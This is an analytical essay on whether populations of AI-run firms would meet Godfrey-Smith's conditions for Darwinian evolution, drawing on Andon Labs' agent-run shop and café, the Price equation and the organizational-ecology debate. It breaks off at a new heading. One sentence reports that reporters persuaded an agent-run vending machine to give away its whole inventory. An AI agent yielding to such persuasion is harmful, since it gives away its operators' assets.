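# Whether populations of AI-run organizations would meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution

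## What makes a population Darwinian

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals. Later writers applied it to genes, cells within a body, popular songs and business firms, and biologists and philosophers still disagree about how many of these applications are valid.

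AI-run firms are a new candidate for a Darwinian population. An AI-run firm is an organization in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through long tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. Much of what makes such a firm run is its configuration, which is stored in files and settings: the choice of model, the prompts, the tools, the workflows, the stored memory and the decision rules. An AI-run firm could copy its whole configuration to a new subsidiary or license it to outsiders, whereas a human firm cannot duplicate its experienced staff. A population of AI-run firms might then evolve by natural selection, accumulating improvements over many rounds, or it might only lose its weaker members and otherwise stay the same.

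No large population of AI-run firms exists yet, so nobody can observe whether one evolves by natural selection. But we can set the standard for judging one in advance. The most detailed one available comes from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* describes the properties a collection of things needs for selection to have much effect on it.

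### How close existing businesses come

The closest cases are businesses from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see where the agents fail. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the instruction to run a shop. Luna uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it made nearly every decision in planning and stocking the shop, Andon Market, including the logo, the interior, the goods and the hiring of two employees. By August, Luna had also fired a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), although it had lost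 track of the policy it wrote and first needed a reminder. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where an agent running on Google's Gemini handles everything from hiring to inventory, while human baristas make and serve the coffee.

These businesses fit the definition, since AI agents make most of the operating decisions. Co-founder Lukas Petersson overstates the agents' control when he speaks, in Fortune (2026), of zero human "decision-makers". He told reporters that people helped with the lease and the permits, and Andon Labs employs and pays the shop's staff and says it will step in when needed. So humans kept the decisions about founding, funding and rescuing the business, which determine whether a firm multiplies. The founders do not intend this one to multiply, since they have written, as Observer notes, that they are not trying to build a worldwide chain of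 AI-run stores.

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform underneath its businesses, to outside users through a waiting list. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the user sets a general direction, a supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents to it, and Pion supplies a terminal, email, telephone, browser and banking. Vending machines, the shop, the café and some radio stations already run on Pion, all at a loss. This handful of firms, nearly all with one owner, shows that the definition has real examples, but there are far too few of them to observe selection.

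### Lewontin's three conditions

Claims about natural selection usually start from a short list of conditions by the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, who published one version in 1970 and a tidier one a decade later. The later version has three conditions. Members of the population must differ in their traits (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction).

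An invented example shows why each condition is needed. Of four AI-run bookkeeping firms, two check every invoice twice and two check once. Each double-checking firm founds three new firms before it closes, each single-checking firm founds one, and new firms keep the parent's rule. The next round has eight firms, six of which double-check, so the share of double-checkers has risen from a half to three quarters. Without variation, the share would not change, because if all four firms double-checked at the start, all their successors would too. If the firms varied but each founded two new ones, the next round would have four of each kind, and the share would stay at a half. If new firms chose their rule by coin toss instead of inheriting it, the double-checkers would still found three times as many firms, but on average half of the new firms would double-check, as before.

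The same arithmetic has a general form, named after the population geneticist George Price:

Change in the average of Z = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

The trait, z, is 1 for firms that double-check and 0 for the rest. Relative fitness, w, is a firm's number of offspring divided by the population average, and it is 1.5 for the double-checkers and 0.5 for the others. The covariance measures how much the trait and reproductive success vary together, and here it is 0.25. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. If new firms copy their parents faithfully, this term is zero and the share of double-checkers rises by 0.25. If they choose by coin toss, it is −0.25, which cancels the gain. Most real cases lie between these two. If a new firm keeps its parent's rule four times in five and otherwise takes the opposite rule, the share rises only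 from 50% to 65%. Heritability, defined as the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents, is then 0.6, and multiplying it by the covariance of 0.25 gives the rise of 0.15.

Lewontin's list looks like a recipe: combine three ingredients and change follows. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, collected cases in which it fails, and several of them would arise easily among firms that copy software. One is about speed. Suppose that every individual splits into two, but type A does so daily and type B every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, so a count of offspring finds no difference, and yet A takes over. The growth factor λ of each type comes from the equation

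1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) the number of offspring at that age. It gives 2 a day for A and about 1.41 for B. After four days one A has become sixteen and one B has become four. Two AI-run firms that each found two subsidiaries, one within a week and the other within a year, differ in just this way.

In another case, which Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable, with a slope of 0.74, but offspring also tend to start out poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel, so average wealth doesn't change. Something similar could happen with firms if every copy started without the customer history that made its parent good. Godfrey-Smith also describes a population of six in which the individual with the most offspring is tall, but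 three of its seven offspring are short. Height is highly heritable across the whole population, but average height doesn't change because the parent with the most offspring doesn't reliably pass its height on. The commercial equivalent would be a widely licensed firm whose licensees keep altering what they bought.

Godfrey-Smith deliberately leaves out some conditions that people often expect on such a list. Variation need not be random, because selection can also work on changes that someone designed as improvements, although it then explains less of the result. A breeder can also do the selecting instead of nature. So an AI agent that rewrites its own prompts on purpose, or an investor who picks which firms to copy, doesn't rule out Darwinian evolution. The list also doesn't require replicators, which are units that pass on their structure almost unaltered. Offspring need only resemble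 their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation.

### From a yes-or-no test to degrees

Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper suggests that any list of conditions for evolution trades generality against predictive power. Lewontin's version predicts change, but only for an idealized population in which everyone reproduces at once and is then replaced by the next generation. The biologist John Endler's version covers nearly every real case, but it needs so many qualifications that it predicts very little.

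The 2009 book replaces the single boundary with a space of several dimensions, in which populations are placed according to how strongly they show each Darwinian feature. Three terms mark regions of that space. Paradigm cases are populations that can evolve complex new adaptations, such as an eye or an immune system, through selection that builds on its own earlier results. Minimal cases meet Lewontin's bare conditions and perhaps nothing more. The four bookkeeping firms are a minimal case, since double-checking alone will not turn them into something new. Marginal cases meet the conditions only in part, for instance because it is unclear which members are the parents of which.

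The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends drawing no sharp line around "Darwinian" populations in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews and replies with the same title as the book. He points out that evolution produces intermediate forms, so a Darwinian should not expect a sharp line. Whether a virus is alive matters less than which features it shares with bacteria and with people. He also thinks the book covers too little of the gradient between things that multiply and things that merely last or grow, a criticism that is relevant to companies.

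Almost any collection of businesses will satisfy Lewontin's list to some extent, so learning that AI-run firms satisfy it would tell us little. It is more useful to ask whether they would form a minimal or a paradigm population. A minimal population would be a market whose mix of firms shifts, while a paradigm population would be a market that produces new things no one designed.

### Five parameters

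How Darwinian a population is depends mostly on five dimensions: how faithfully members inherit traits (H), how much members vary (V), how smooth the fitness landscape is (C), how much a member's success depends on its own character (S), and how strongly members compete to reproduce (α).

H is high when offspring reliably resemble their own parents. An AI-run firm with high H would found subsidiaries that start with its entire configuration and keep it, so a strict refund policy would persist for several generations. H would be low if new owners licensed the configuration but then swapped the model, rewrote the prompts and connected other tools, until the new firm resembled its parent no more than it resembled an unrelated firm. When H falls too far, copying errors destroy useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Digital files can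 be copied exactly, which suggests a very high H, but agents don't always copy files. SFist reports that Luna struggled to reproduce its own logo, a plain smiley face, each time it used it. Intelligence can also lower H. Godfrey-Smith observes that the Darwinian pattern in human culture disappears once people draw on too many sources and think too hard about what they take from them. A capable agent setting up a new business might likewise draw on a hundred earlier businesses and create one that doesn't resemble any of them.

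Selection can't change a population whose members are all alike, even if copying is perfect. V measures how much the members differ. It would be high if AI-run firms used different models, negotiated and priced in different ways, and kept producing new differences from round to round. It would be low if ten thousand firms came from one template on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which many different agents and firms depend). Unless those copies change, ten thousand of them give selection no more variation to act on than ten would, so the number of firms can make a population look more varied than it is.

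C can be pictured as the smoothness of a landscape in which each point is a possible configuration, similar configurations lie close together, and height is the number of offspring a firm with that configuration would leave. In a smooth landscape, small steps change the height a little, and a population can climb by keeping each small improvement. In a rugged one, a small step may cause a large drop, and populations get stuck on low hills because every path to a higher one passes through lower ground. An AI-run shop has high C where a slightly lower reorder threshold means slightly less waste, and low C where changing one sentence in a prompt turns a careful manager into one that anybody can persuade to give away the stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an earlier vending machine with Andon Labs technology that went bankrupt after newspaper reporters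 persuaded the agent to give away its whole inventory. One bankruptcy can't show how smooth the landscape is, but it does suggest that a firm can be sound in most respects and still fail outright because of a single habit.

S measures how far differences in reproduction depend on individuals' intrinsic character rather than on luck or location. Burian (2010), in his review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives an example of luck in which lightning kills one twin before it has offspring, and the other twin has many. Nothing about the twins' own make-up explains the difference. Location matters among the body's cells, where a skin cell cannot have descendants in the next generation, whatever its intrinsic character, because it is outside the line that produces eggs or sperm. When S is low, the population still changes, but without direction, and biologists call this drift.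 Godfrey-Smith therefore treats drift and selection as neighbouring regions of one space rather than as two rival forces.

S would be high among AI-run firms if those with better purchasing or fewer billing errors went on to found more firms, and low if survival depended on having a patient owner, a rich founder or an early mention in the press. Andon Market looks like a low-S firm at present. According to Slashdot, a journalist who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money fast. The shop carries on because Andon Labs is willing to pay for an experiment. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice on the shop's website, concedes that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and argues that curation, pricing and relations with suppliers will have to bring them back. If that proves right, S would rise. But the shop is a novelty because it is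 one of the first of its kind, so its hundredth copy would not inherit that advantage even if it inherited the whole configuration.

Alpha is the degree to which one member's reproduction reduces another's. Where AI-run firms depend on the same scarce resource, such as a fixed pool of investment or a limited number of shop leases, each new subsidiary of one firm leaves less room for the subsidiaries of the others, and alpha is high. Where computing power is cheap and every new firm finds its own customers, alpha is low. A better configuration may then spread quickly without displacing worse ones, which also multiply, but more slowly. Competition for customers doesn't by itself make alpha high, because two firms may compete hard for sales without either affecting whether the other founds new firms.

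Godfrey-Smith regards competition for reproduction, or alpha, as a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations, though not the only important one. Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, defends that claim but argues that the account also needs exchangeability, a notion from the population geneticist Alan Templeton. Roughly, members of a population are exchangeable if they can take one another's place, either in breeding or in their ecological role. A heron and a crab that hunt the same small fish compete, and the success of one may well reduce the other's offspring, but they don't form one evolving population because neither can take the other's place.

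The objection is a serious one for businesses. Andon Labs' café, shop and radio stations use the same platform and might compete for the same budget, so that opening a second café rules out another radio station. It would still be odd to treat the spread of cafés as the evolution of radio stations. Only firms that could take over each other's line of work belong in the same Darwinian population, so a count of "AI-run firms" overstates the size of any such population, perhaps by a lot. However, an AI-run firm may be able to change its line of work far more easily than a crab can change how it lives, since the same agents could run a café one month and a bookshop the next. How exchangeable such firms are would then depend on how much of a firm's configuration is specific to its line of work.

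### Cells, animals and viruses

All of this assumes that the members of the population reproduce. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterial cell is a simple reproducer because it divides using its own machinery and isn't made of smaller things that can do the same. An animal is a collective reproducer because its cells can also reproduce. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because its structure is copied by the machinery of the cell it has infected. Burian explains that genes are scaffolded too, since they depend on the cell around them.

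Collective reproducers also vary by degree, on three further parameters. B, for bottleneck, is the extent to which each new individual starts from something small, as a human starts from one fertilized cell. G is the extent of reproductive specialization, such as the division between cells that can found a new generation and cells that cannot. I is the integration of the whole. Humans and oaks score high on all three. A buffalo herd that splits in two has no narrow starting point and no specialized breeding part, so it is a doubtful case of reproduction.

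An AI-run firm could resemble more than one of these. It contains agents that someone can copy separately, as an animal contains cells. It also resembles a virus, since a configuration by itself cannot register a company, open a bank account or supply the computing power its agents run on. This dependence does not stop evolution. Influenza viruses, for example, evolve quickly enough to call for a new vaccine most years. But it does shift control, because the rate of copying then depends on outside machinery and whoever operates it.

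A company could count as the parent of a new one even if all it does is send it files. An exchange in Dennett and colleagues discusses a similar case. Dennett imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer program mixes the two sequences as egg and sperm would, a laboratory builds DNA to the resulting specification, and a child called Hal is born from it. Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal is their offspring, because structure in the parents leads, by some causal route, to similar structure in a new generation. He considered a route through a computer merely unusual. Dennett took the case as proof that inheritance is fundamentally the transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith replied that information processing is just one way of re-creating structure. Shortly afterwards, the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and Godfrey-Smith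 remarked that it had a formal parent, which supplied the pattern, and a material parent, which supplied the body.

A new AI-run firm could have the same mixed parentage, with its configuration from one company and its money, legal identity and computing power from others. Under Godfrey-Smith's account, such a firm could belong to a Darwinian population, though its place there might be only marginal. AI-run firms could conceivably fall at either end of each of the five scales, and evidence is needed to determine where they actually would.

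## When copying an AI-run firm is growth and when it is reproduction

Companies differ widely in how well they are run, and bankruptcy removes many of the bad ones, yet the best companies do not replace the rest with copies of themselves. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, asks why in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. If companies evolved, he suggests, they might all now descend from a single hyper-efficient "ur-corporation" of 50 years ago, with every other line bankrupt or bought up. Instead, large gaps in efficiency persist, and successful companies tend to grow sluggish until an unrelated newcomer takes their customers.

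Branwen argues that companies have variation and selection but not replication. When a bacterium divides, the result is hard to tell from the original, but a division that a corporation spins off may be nothing like its parent, and a company that it buys keeps its old character. He attributes this to corporations being made of people, who can't be copied the way DNA or software can. He thinks a company may not even be able to replicate itself over time, which would explain why companies seem to age.

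This condition is stricter than natural selection requires. Selection could still act if spinoffs kept only a fifth of their parents' advantages. Branwen's argument therefore supports low heritability better than it supports zero heritability. It also relies on a broad impression of business history, such as the similarity he sees between the Medici bank's failures and those of banks today. Franchise chains complicate the argument, since their business depends on copying outlets.

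AI would remove the obstacle, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AGIs, meaning AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team whose members work well together. It could also make a hundred copies of an AI equivalent of Elon Musk and give each $100 million to start a company in a different industry. Whichever AI did a job best could become the template for a "descendant organization". Patel is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work, an estimate that doesn't apply to the agents that run shops today. The estimate covers his whole picture, including AI chief executives and merged memories, so his confidence in the copying alone should be at least as high.

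### One giant firm or many descendants

Patel's essay also describes a future in which firms leave hardly any descendants. He imagines "mega-Sundar", a central AI named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, which keeps sending out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn. He asks why such a firm would ever buy from another company when it could copy the talent it needs. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of dealing through a market, and on his theory firms grow as coordination inside them gets cheaper. Copies of one AI could coordinate at very little cost, so Patel expects much larger firms. He doesn't think a single "gigafirm" is inevitable, because he accepts Branwen's point that a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want and that profits and losses are needed to correct them.

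Copying an AI-run firm could produce one larger firm or a population of separate ones. Patel's claim that AI firms will evolve better than human firms is most plausible if the copies become independent, but in his account of merging they never do. If every copy keeps reporting to the centre and taking instructions from it, the firm has grown, and selection among firms still has only one firm to act on.

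Replacing a firm doesn't create a population either. Suppose an AI-run firm moves its configuration to a newer foundation model and shuts down the old version. In *Individuals*, a chapter from a later book, Godfrey-Smith points out that a caterpillar can only ever turn into one butterfly, and that where each "parent" can have only one "offspring", fitness can differ only if some have none, so the population has to keep shrinking. A market in which firms only renewed themselves or closed could lose its weaker members, but the number of firms with a good configuration would never grow.

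### Aspens, strawberries and dandelions

Botanists have argued for decades about whether plants that copy themselves are growing or reproducing. Thousands of seemingly separate quaking aspens, spread over many acres, may all have grown from one root system. A strawberry sends out runners that take root and form new plants, which live separately once the runners break, as they easily do. Dandelions make seeds without sex, so each seedling is a clone of its parent but was never attached to it as a plant. The botanist John Harper called each such unit a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet.

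On one view, all of this is growth, because only something genetically new counts as a new individual. An oak is one individual although it has many branches. An aspen grove differs from an oak mainly in that its connections are underground, and a strawberry's connections are just flimsier. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen extended this reasoning to dandelions, describing all the plants of one clone as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

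The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* describes a team of biologists that found high genetic identity among fungus samples from a large area of Michigan and concluded that they belonged to one individual, more than 1,500 years old and weighing over ten tons. Other scientists doubted that it was one individual. A census of AI-run firms would have the same problem if it compared only their files, since a thousand identical configurations could belong to one business or to a thousand.

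Godfrey-Smith (2009) rejects genetic novelty as a test of reproduction because it fails for bacteria. When one of two strains in a dish multiplies because it can cope with a toxin, that is natural selection. But if reproduction required new genes, bacteria that divided without mutating would only be growing. The test would also count human identical twins as two parts of one person.

Cells in one body also differ slightly in their DNA. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 single-letter mutations each time a human cell divides, so two cells in one body that separated 40 divisions ago would differ at about 144 places. He argues that being a copy is a matter of type, while reproduction concerns tokens, the particular things that one can count. A perfect copy of an AI-run firm can therefore be its offspring. Selection could not favour the copy over its identical siblings, but it could favour the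 whole family over firms with other configurations.

He doesn't require offspring to be detached, either. If a strawberry produces ramets that vary, differ in how many further ramets they produce, and pass on their peculiarities, the conditions for Darwinian change are met. It doesn't matter whether this is true reproduction, since "reproduction-like processes are enough". The outlets of an AI-run chain could meet the same standard while still attached to the chain. They would have to differ, their differences would have to affect how many new outlets each one gave rise to, and new outlets would have to keep the peculiarities of the outlet they came from.

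### Bottleneck, specialization and integration

When a firm made of agents multiplies, we can say either that the firm has reproduced or that only its agents have, as when a buffalo herd splits. Godfrey-Smith uses three measures to judge how clearly a collective reproduces in its own right: bottleneck (B), reproductive specialization (G) and integration (I). In *Individuals*, he scores each as 0, ½ or 1.

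B, the bottleneck, matters because a body that starts from one cell has to be built anew, so a small early mutation can have many later effects. Similarly, changing one line in a new firm's starting configuration can affect every agent the firm ever runs. The same edit to one agent in an established firm may affect nothing else. Dandelion seeds begin as one cell, so Godfrey-Smith disagrees with Janzen and counts them as offspring. Aspens and strawberries have a partial bottleneck, since a new shoot starts with more than one cell but is much smaller than the plant it becomes.

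A honey bee colony has a high G because the queen and drones reproduce and the workers do not. An AI-run firm would have a high G if one agent held the money, the authority and the master copy needed to set up new firms. If daily business never changed that master copy, new firms would inherit none of what the parent firm's agents had learned, just as children don't inherit mutations in a parent's skin. Oaks have a much lower G, and a mutation in a growing branch can end up in that branch's pollen. Similarly, a firm that set up new firms by copying its working files would pass on its latest habits.

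I measures how much the parts divide the labour and depend on one another. In a thesis on how new kinds of individual evolve, Paul Ryan illustrates all three measures with bees. A honey bee colony scores high on each. Communal sweat bees live together, but their communities score low because every female can reproduce, there is no bottleneck and none of the bees specializes.

High B and G also weaken selection among the parts, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing them. A body's cells vary little because they all come from one cell, and few of them can leave descendants outside the body. Ryan objects that division of labour, reproductive or otherwise, itself evolves, so it looks more like a result of selection on collectives than a condition for it. The objection matters less for firms, since a designer can give an AI-run firm a founding department on its first day. But it is still a good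 reason to treat G and I as signs of reproduction rather than requirements for it.

### From one outlet to a hundred

Suppose an AI-run stationery shop expands from one outlet to 100, each with agents for buying, pricing and customer service. It could do so in at least three ways.

An AI-run firm could run all 100 of its outlets as instances under one account with a shared memory. If one outlet records that a supplier delivers late, the other 99 can use that information at once. A new outlet starts with everything in the shared memory, so it passes through less of a bottleneck than even an aspen shoot does. No outlet can found another, because the central account opens them all, and an outlet cut off from the shared memory would stop working.

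An AI-run firm could instead set up subsidiaries. Each receives a copy of the configuration and builds up its own memory, but all profits go into one pool, and the parent company decides where to open next. A subsidiary starts small but has its parent's money and contracts to support it, like a strawberry plant still attached to its runner. It runs its own operations but cannot finance itself. The group as a whole has a high G because the parent acts like the queen in an insect colony and the subsidiaries like workers, but a subsidiary on its own has no G. If a subsidiary doubles its profits, it gets no more offspring unless the parent chooses to copy it.

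The outlets could instead be independent firms. Each starts with a set of files, some capital and an empty memory, and keeps what it earns. One agent in each firm has the authority to found others, but it does so using the working files that its colleagues edit every day, so reproductive specialization is only partial.

In the scores below, the outlet is the thing that might be reproducing. The scores are judgments, and someone else might score one or two of them half a point higher or lower.

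| How the shop expands | B | G | I | What can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances, one account, shared memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only the whole firm |
| Subsidiaries, pooled profits | ½ | 0 | ½ | Mainly the parent company |
| Independent firms, own capital and memory | 1 | ½ | 1 | Each outlet |

Central updates can undo much of this. Say the average outlet refunds up to $50 without asking questions and one outlet refunds up to $60. Every night, head office moves each outlet's limit a tenth of the way towards the average. After n nights, the fraction of the original difference that remains is

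(1 − 0.1)ⁿ

which is about 0.04 after 30 nights, so an outlet founded from this one a month later inherits 42 cents of the $10. Even if generous outlets founded so many others that faithful copying would raise the average by $2 a generation, the actual rise would be about 8 cents. An update that overwrites the whole configuration removes the difference in one night.

The chain could still improve. Head office could copy the best outlet's settings to the other 99, which would be much quicker than waiting for them to fail. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, do something roughly similar when they make other proteins of the same kind take on their shape. Godfrey-Smith calls prions a very dubious case of reproduction, because the "offspring" already existed and has only been reshaped. The 99 overwritten outlets also existed already, so their improvement is better described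 as one firm learning than as natural selection among a hundred.

How well a single firm learns depends on how it experiments. Suppose one change in a hundred is an improvement, and each independently run firm tries one change a month. A hundred such firms will find about one improvement a month. A chain that tries one change a month in all its outlets at once will need about eight years to find one. It could catch up by trying a different change in each outlet, but it would then need a reliable way to tell which change worked. Branwen points out that bankruptcy is a trustworthy measure but gives only one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. Internal measures are faster and more detailed, but they can be wrong for years.

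Ryan would question whether growth and reproduction need separating at all. He defines fitness as how much of the world a living thing occupies through space and time, so growing and lasting longer count as well as having offspring. By that measure, our stationery shop may have done equally well in all three versions. Growth does change a market, since if the shop takes most of the trade, most customers will meet its refund policy, however it expanded. But evolutionary change in Ryan's account still requires fitness to vary together with some trait. Growth can change what a market consists of once, but when one uniform firm has the whole market, selection has no variation left to act on.

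### Whether legal separateness settles the matter

A lawyer might instead count firms by legal registration. Each registered company is a legal person with its own assets and debts, so a hundred registered companies count as a hundred firms, while a company with a hundred branches is still one firm. This test is easy to apply and, unlike B, G and I, leaves little room for argument.

Using the company register to identify reproduction would give the wrong answer for a group that registered a hundred companies and overwrote all their configurations every night. The register would show a hundred parents and offspring, but no difference between them would last long enough to be inherited. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) gives a small illustration of why separate copies need not become different. It describes an agent on a public blockchain whose neural network is calculated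 from the agent's private cryptographic key. Agents with different keys diverged in their behaviour, while agents with the same key showed no difference. These networks had only 416 weights and didn't learn or reproduce, so the results can't be used to estimate how fast real firms would drift apart.

Legal separateness still affects selection. A subsidiary with its own debts can usually fail without making the others fail, and one that owns its profits may be able to spend them on founding another subsidiary. Incorporation can therefore make an outlet more of a unit and make its fate depend more on how it is run. But a company could give its branches much the same independence without registering any of them. Each branch manager, human or AI, could keep a separate memory, reinvest the branch's own profits in new branches and start them from the branch's own files. Those branches would meet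 the strawberry standard even though they were all legally part of one company.

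## The dispute over whether organizations have replicators

Branches can evolve only if each new branch inherits something from the one that founded it. Philosophers and management scholars have argued since 2009 about whether human firms inherit from one another in the way Darwinian evolution requires. The argument began over organizational ecology, a theory the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why there are so many or so few kinds of organization.

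The usual explanation was that managers notice when a market has changed and adapt their companies to suit it. Hannan and Freeman thought most organizations were too rigid for that. On their account, an organization keeps most of the structure it had at its founding, so an industry changes mainly because new kinds of organization open and old kinds close (Dollimore 2013, *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique*). They therefore studied rates of founding, failure and structural change across whole populations and paid little attention to individual managers' decisions. They presented the theory as Darwinian but admitted they could not explain how organizations pass anything on.

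### Sets and lineages

Reydon and Scholz (2014) restate their 2009 objection to this theory in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*. Organizational ecologists define a population as all the organizations with the same form, such as all the breweries in a country. Members can vary only within the limits of that definition. If a brewery becomes an entirely new kind of organization, it leaves the population, which shrinks by one instead of evolving.

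Biologists define a population by descent and mating instead. Its members can look quite unlike their ancestors and still belong, so there is no limit to how far the population can change. Reproduction also makes later generations resemble the successful members of earlier ones. Because few genes arrive from outside, a new trait has time to spread before other traits dilute it. A set of similar organizations has none of these properties. Selection can remove some of its members but can't build a new form out of the rest, and a theory of organizational diversity needs to explain how new forms arise.

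Suppose an AI-run bookshop founds a firm that sells book covers, and that firm founds another that prints packaging. An analyst who traces descent would see a lineage that has changed its trade twice. By Matthewson's standard, the printer no longer belongs to the bookshop's population, because neither could take the other's place, but it split off from that population much as a new species does. An analyst who studies only "AI-run bookshops" would miss this split and see one shop that never changes.

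The philosopher John Lemos defended organizational ecology in 2009. According to Dollimore, he held that a set can be a real thing in the world, and he questioned how closely a theory must follow Darwin's to count as Darwinian. Reydon and Scholz replied that he had defended the survival of the fittest but overlooked the need for the fittest to reproduce. Dollimore sides with them, and she seems right, because the set of all breweries could be a real thing without any brewery inheriting anything from another.

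Dollimore disagrees with a broader conclusion from 2009, that organizational populations in general "do not have what it takes to participate in evolutionary processes". A bad definition of populations is a defect in one theory, and we can't infer from it whether real firms have descendants. She therefore considers organizational ecology compatible with Darwinism but incomplete, because it lacks an account of inheritance.

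### Routines as replicators

Dollimore borrows the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which pass on their structure, and interactors, which deal with their environment as cohesive wholes. How an interactor fares in its environment affects how much its replicators multiply. In biology, the standard examples are genes and organisms. Dollimore proposes that in business, routines are the replicators and firms are the interactors.

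A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as handling returned goods or deciding when to reorder. In an influential 1982 book, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines to genes and firms to organisms. The firms in their theory also search for improvements, using higher-level routines to review the others and replace those that do badly. A firm can therefore pass on what it has learned. Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck proposed this kind of inheritance for animals, and biologists have largely rejected it. But Scholz and Reydon (2013) point out in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism* that Nelson and Winter offered biology as a useful analogy and did not claim that firms literally evolve.

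Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen do make that claim. They are leading proponents of generalized Darwinism, the view that variation, inheritance and selection operate in society as well as in nature, though through different mechanisms. In *Underqualified* (2011), they describe a replicator as a mechanism, inside an interactor, that holds information and can pass it to a copy. In ordinary replication, the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles it, and information passes from one to the other. A generative replicator must also contain something like a program, which turns signals from the environment into instructions for developing the interactor. Genes meet this further condition, but photocopies and prions don't.

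The extra condition matters because Hodgson and Knudsen think that only generative replication can produce structures of potentially unlimited complexity, and that copying errors must stay low for this potential to grow. Without any replication, selection can act only on members that already exist, as when a fox kills the slower chickens or a slump closes the weaker firms in an industry. Price called this subset selection, and each round uses up some of the variation. In what Hodgson and Knudsen call successor selection, the survivors leave new members that resemble them imperfectly, so new variation keeps appearing. A population of AI-run firms that changed only by losing its weaker members would undergo subset selection.

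Thomas (2018), in *The Claims of Generalized Darwinism*, objects that the framework, unlike Darwin's own theory, is not an explanatory deductive argument. The objection is relevant to AI-run firms because calling a prompt a replicator predicts nothing until someone shows how the number of its copies depends on what happens to the firms that use it.

### Whether firms breed

Reydon and Scholz accept that routines might be replicators, but they object to treating firms as interactors. A successful organism multiplies its genes by leaving offspring that carry them. They argue that successful organizations do not "breed true" and in fact don't breed at all. The biologist Richard Dawkins similarly distinguished reproduction, which produces new organisms, from growth, which only adds parts. Reydon and Scholz also see no reason why routines should pass mainly to organizations of the same kind. Explaining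 how a routine gets from one firm to another wouldn't answer their objection, because routines could spread widely among firms that have no parents or offspring.

Dollimore's (2014) reply, which has the same main title, *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, offers spinoffs, franchises and mergers as evidence that firms do reproduce. Spinoffs are her best case, because employees who leave to found a new firm take routines with them. She cites research on makers of hard disk drives in which know-how from the parent firm affected whether the new firm survived. Franchises also copy closely, but franchisees must follow the formula so strictly that their outlets have few differences to pass on. Mergers, which Dollimore likens to mating, are the weakest case. A merger turns two firms into one instead of adding a new one, as mating usually does, and the merged firm has offspring only if it later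 founds others.

Spinoffs refute the claim that firms never reproduce, but they don't show how faithfully firms do so. Scholz and Reydon themselves treat whether evolution occurs outside the living world as an empirical question, and they place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it does. That burden seems fair, and it applies to claims about AI-run firms as much as to claims about human-run ones.

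However, their demand for a well-buffered reproductive community is too strict. Bacteria divide without mating and sometimes pick up genes from distant relatives, yet they clearly evolve. Dollimore adds that biologists can't always draw clear boundaries around species either, but still study evolution. The criticism of sets still holds, but researchers can address it by defining populations by descent. The point that routines may not pass mainly from parent to offspring is harder to dismiss.

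The four bookkeeping firms show why. The double-checkers founded three times as many firms as the others. Suppose that each new firm copies its parent's rule with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the original four firms at random and copies that firm's rule. The share of double-checkers in the next round is then

0.5 + 0.25p

Suppose half of firms use a rule that gives them three times as many offspring as other firms. The rule's share among new firms rises to 75% if they always copy their parents, but only to 55% if they do so one time in five and otherwise copy a firm picked at random. If they always pick at random, the share stays at 50%. Every copy can be perfect in all three cases, so accurate copying doesn't guarantee high heritability. Selection among firms weakens because rules no longer follow lines of descent. New firms could instead copy whichever firm earned the most,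 which would spread a profitable rule quickly. But the rule would spread by passing between firms, whether or not the firms that used it had offspring.

### Evolution without replicators

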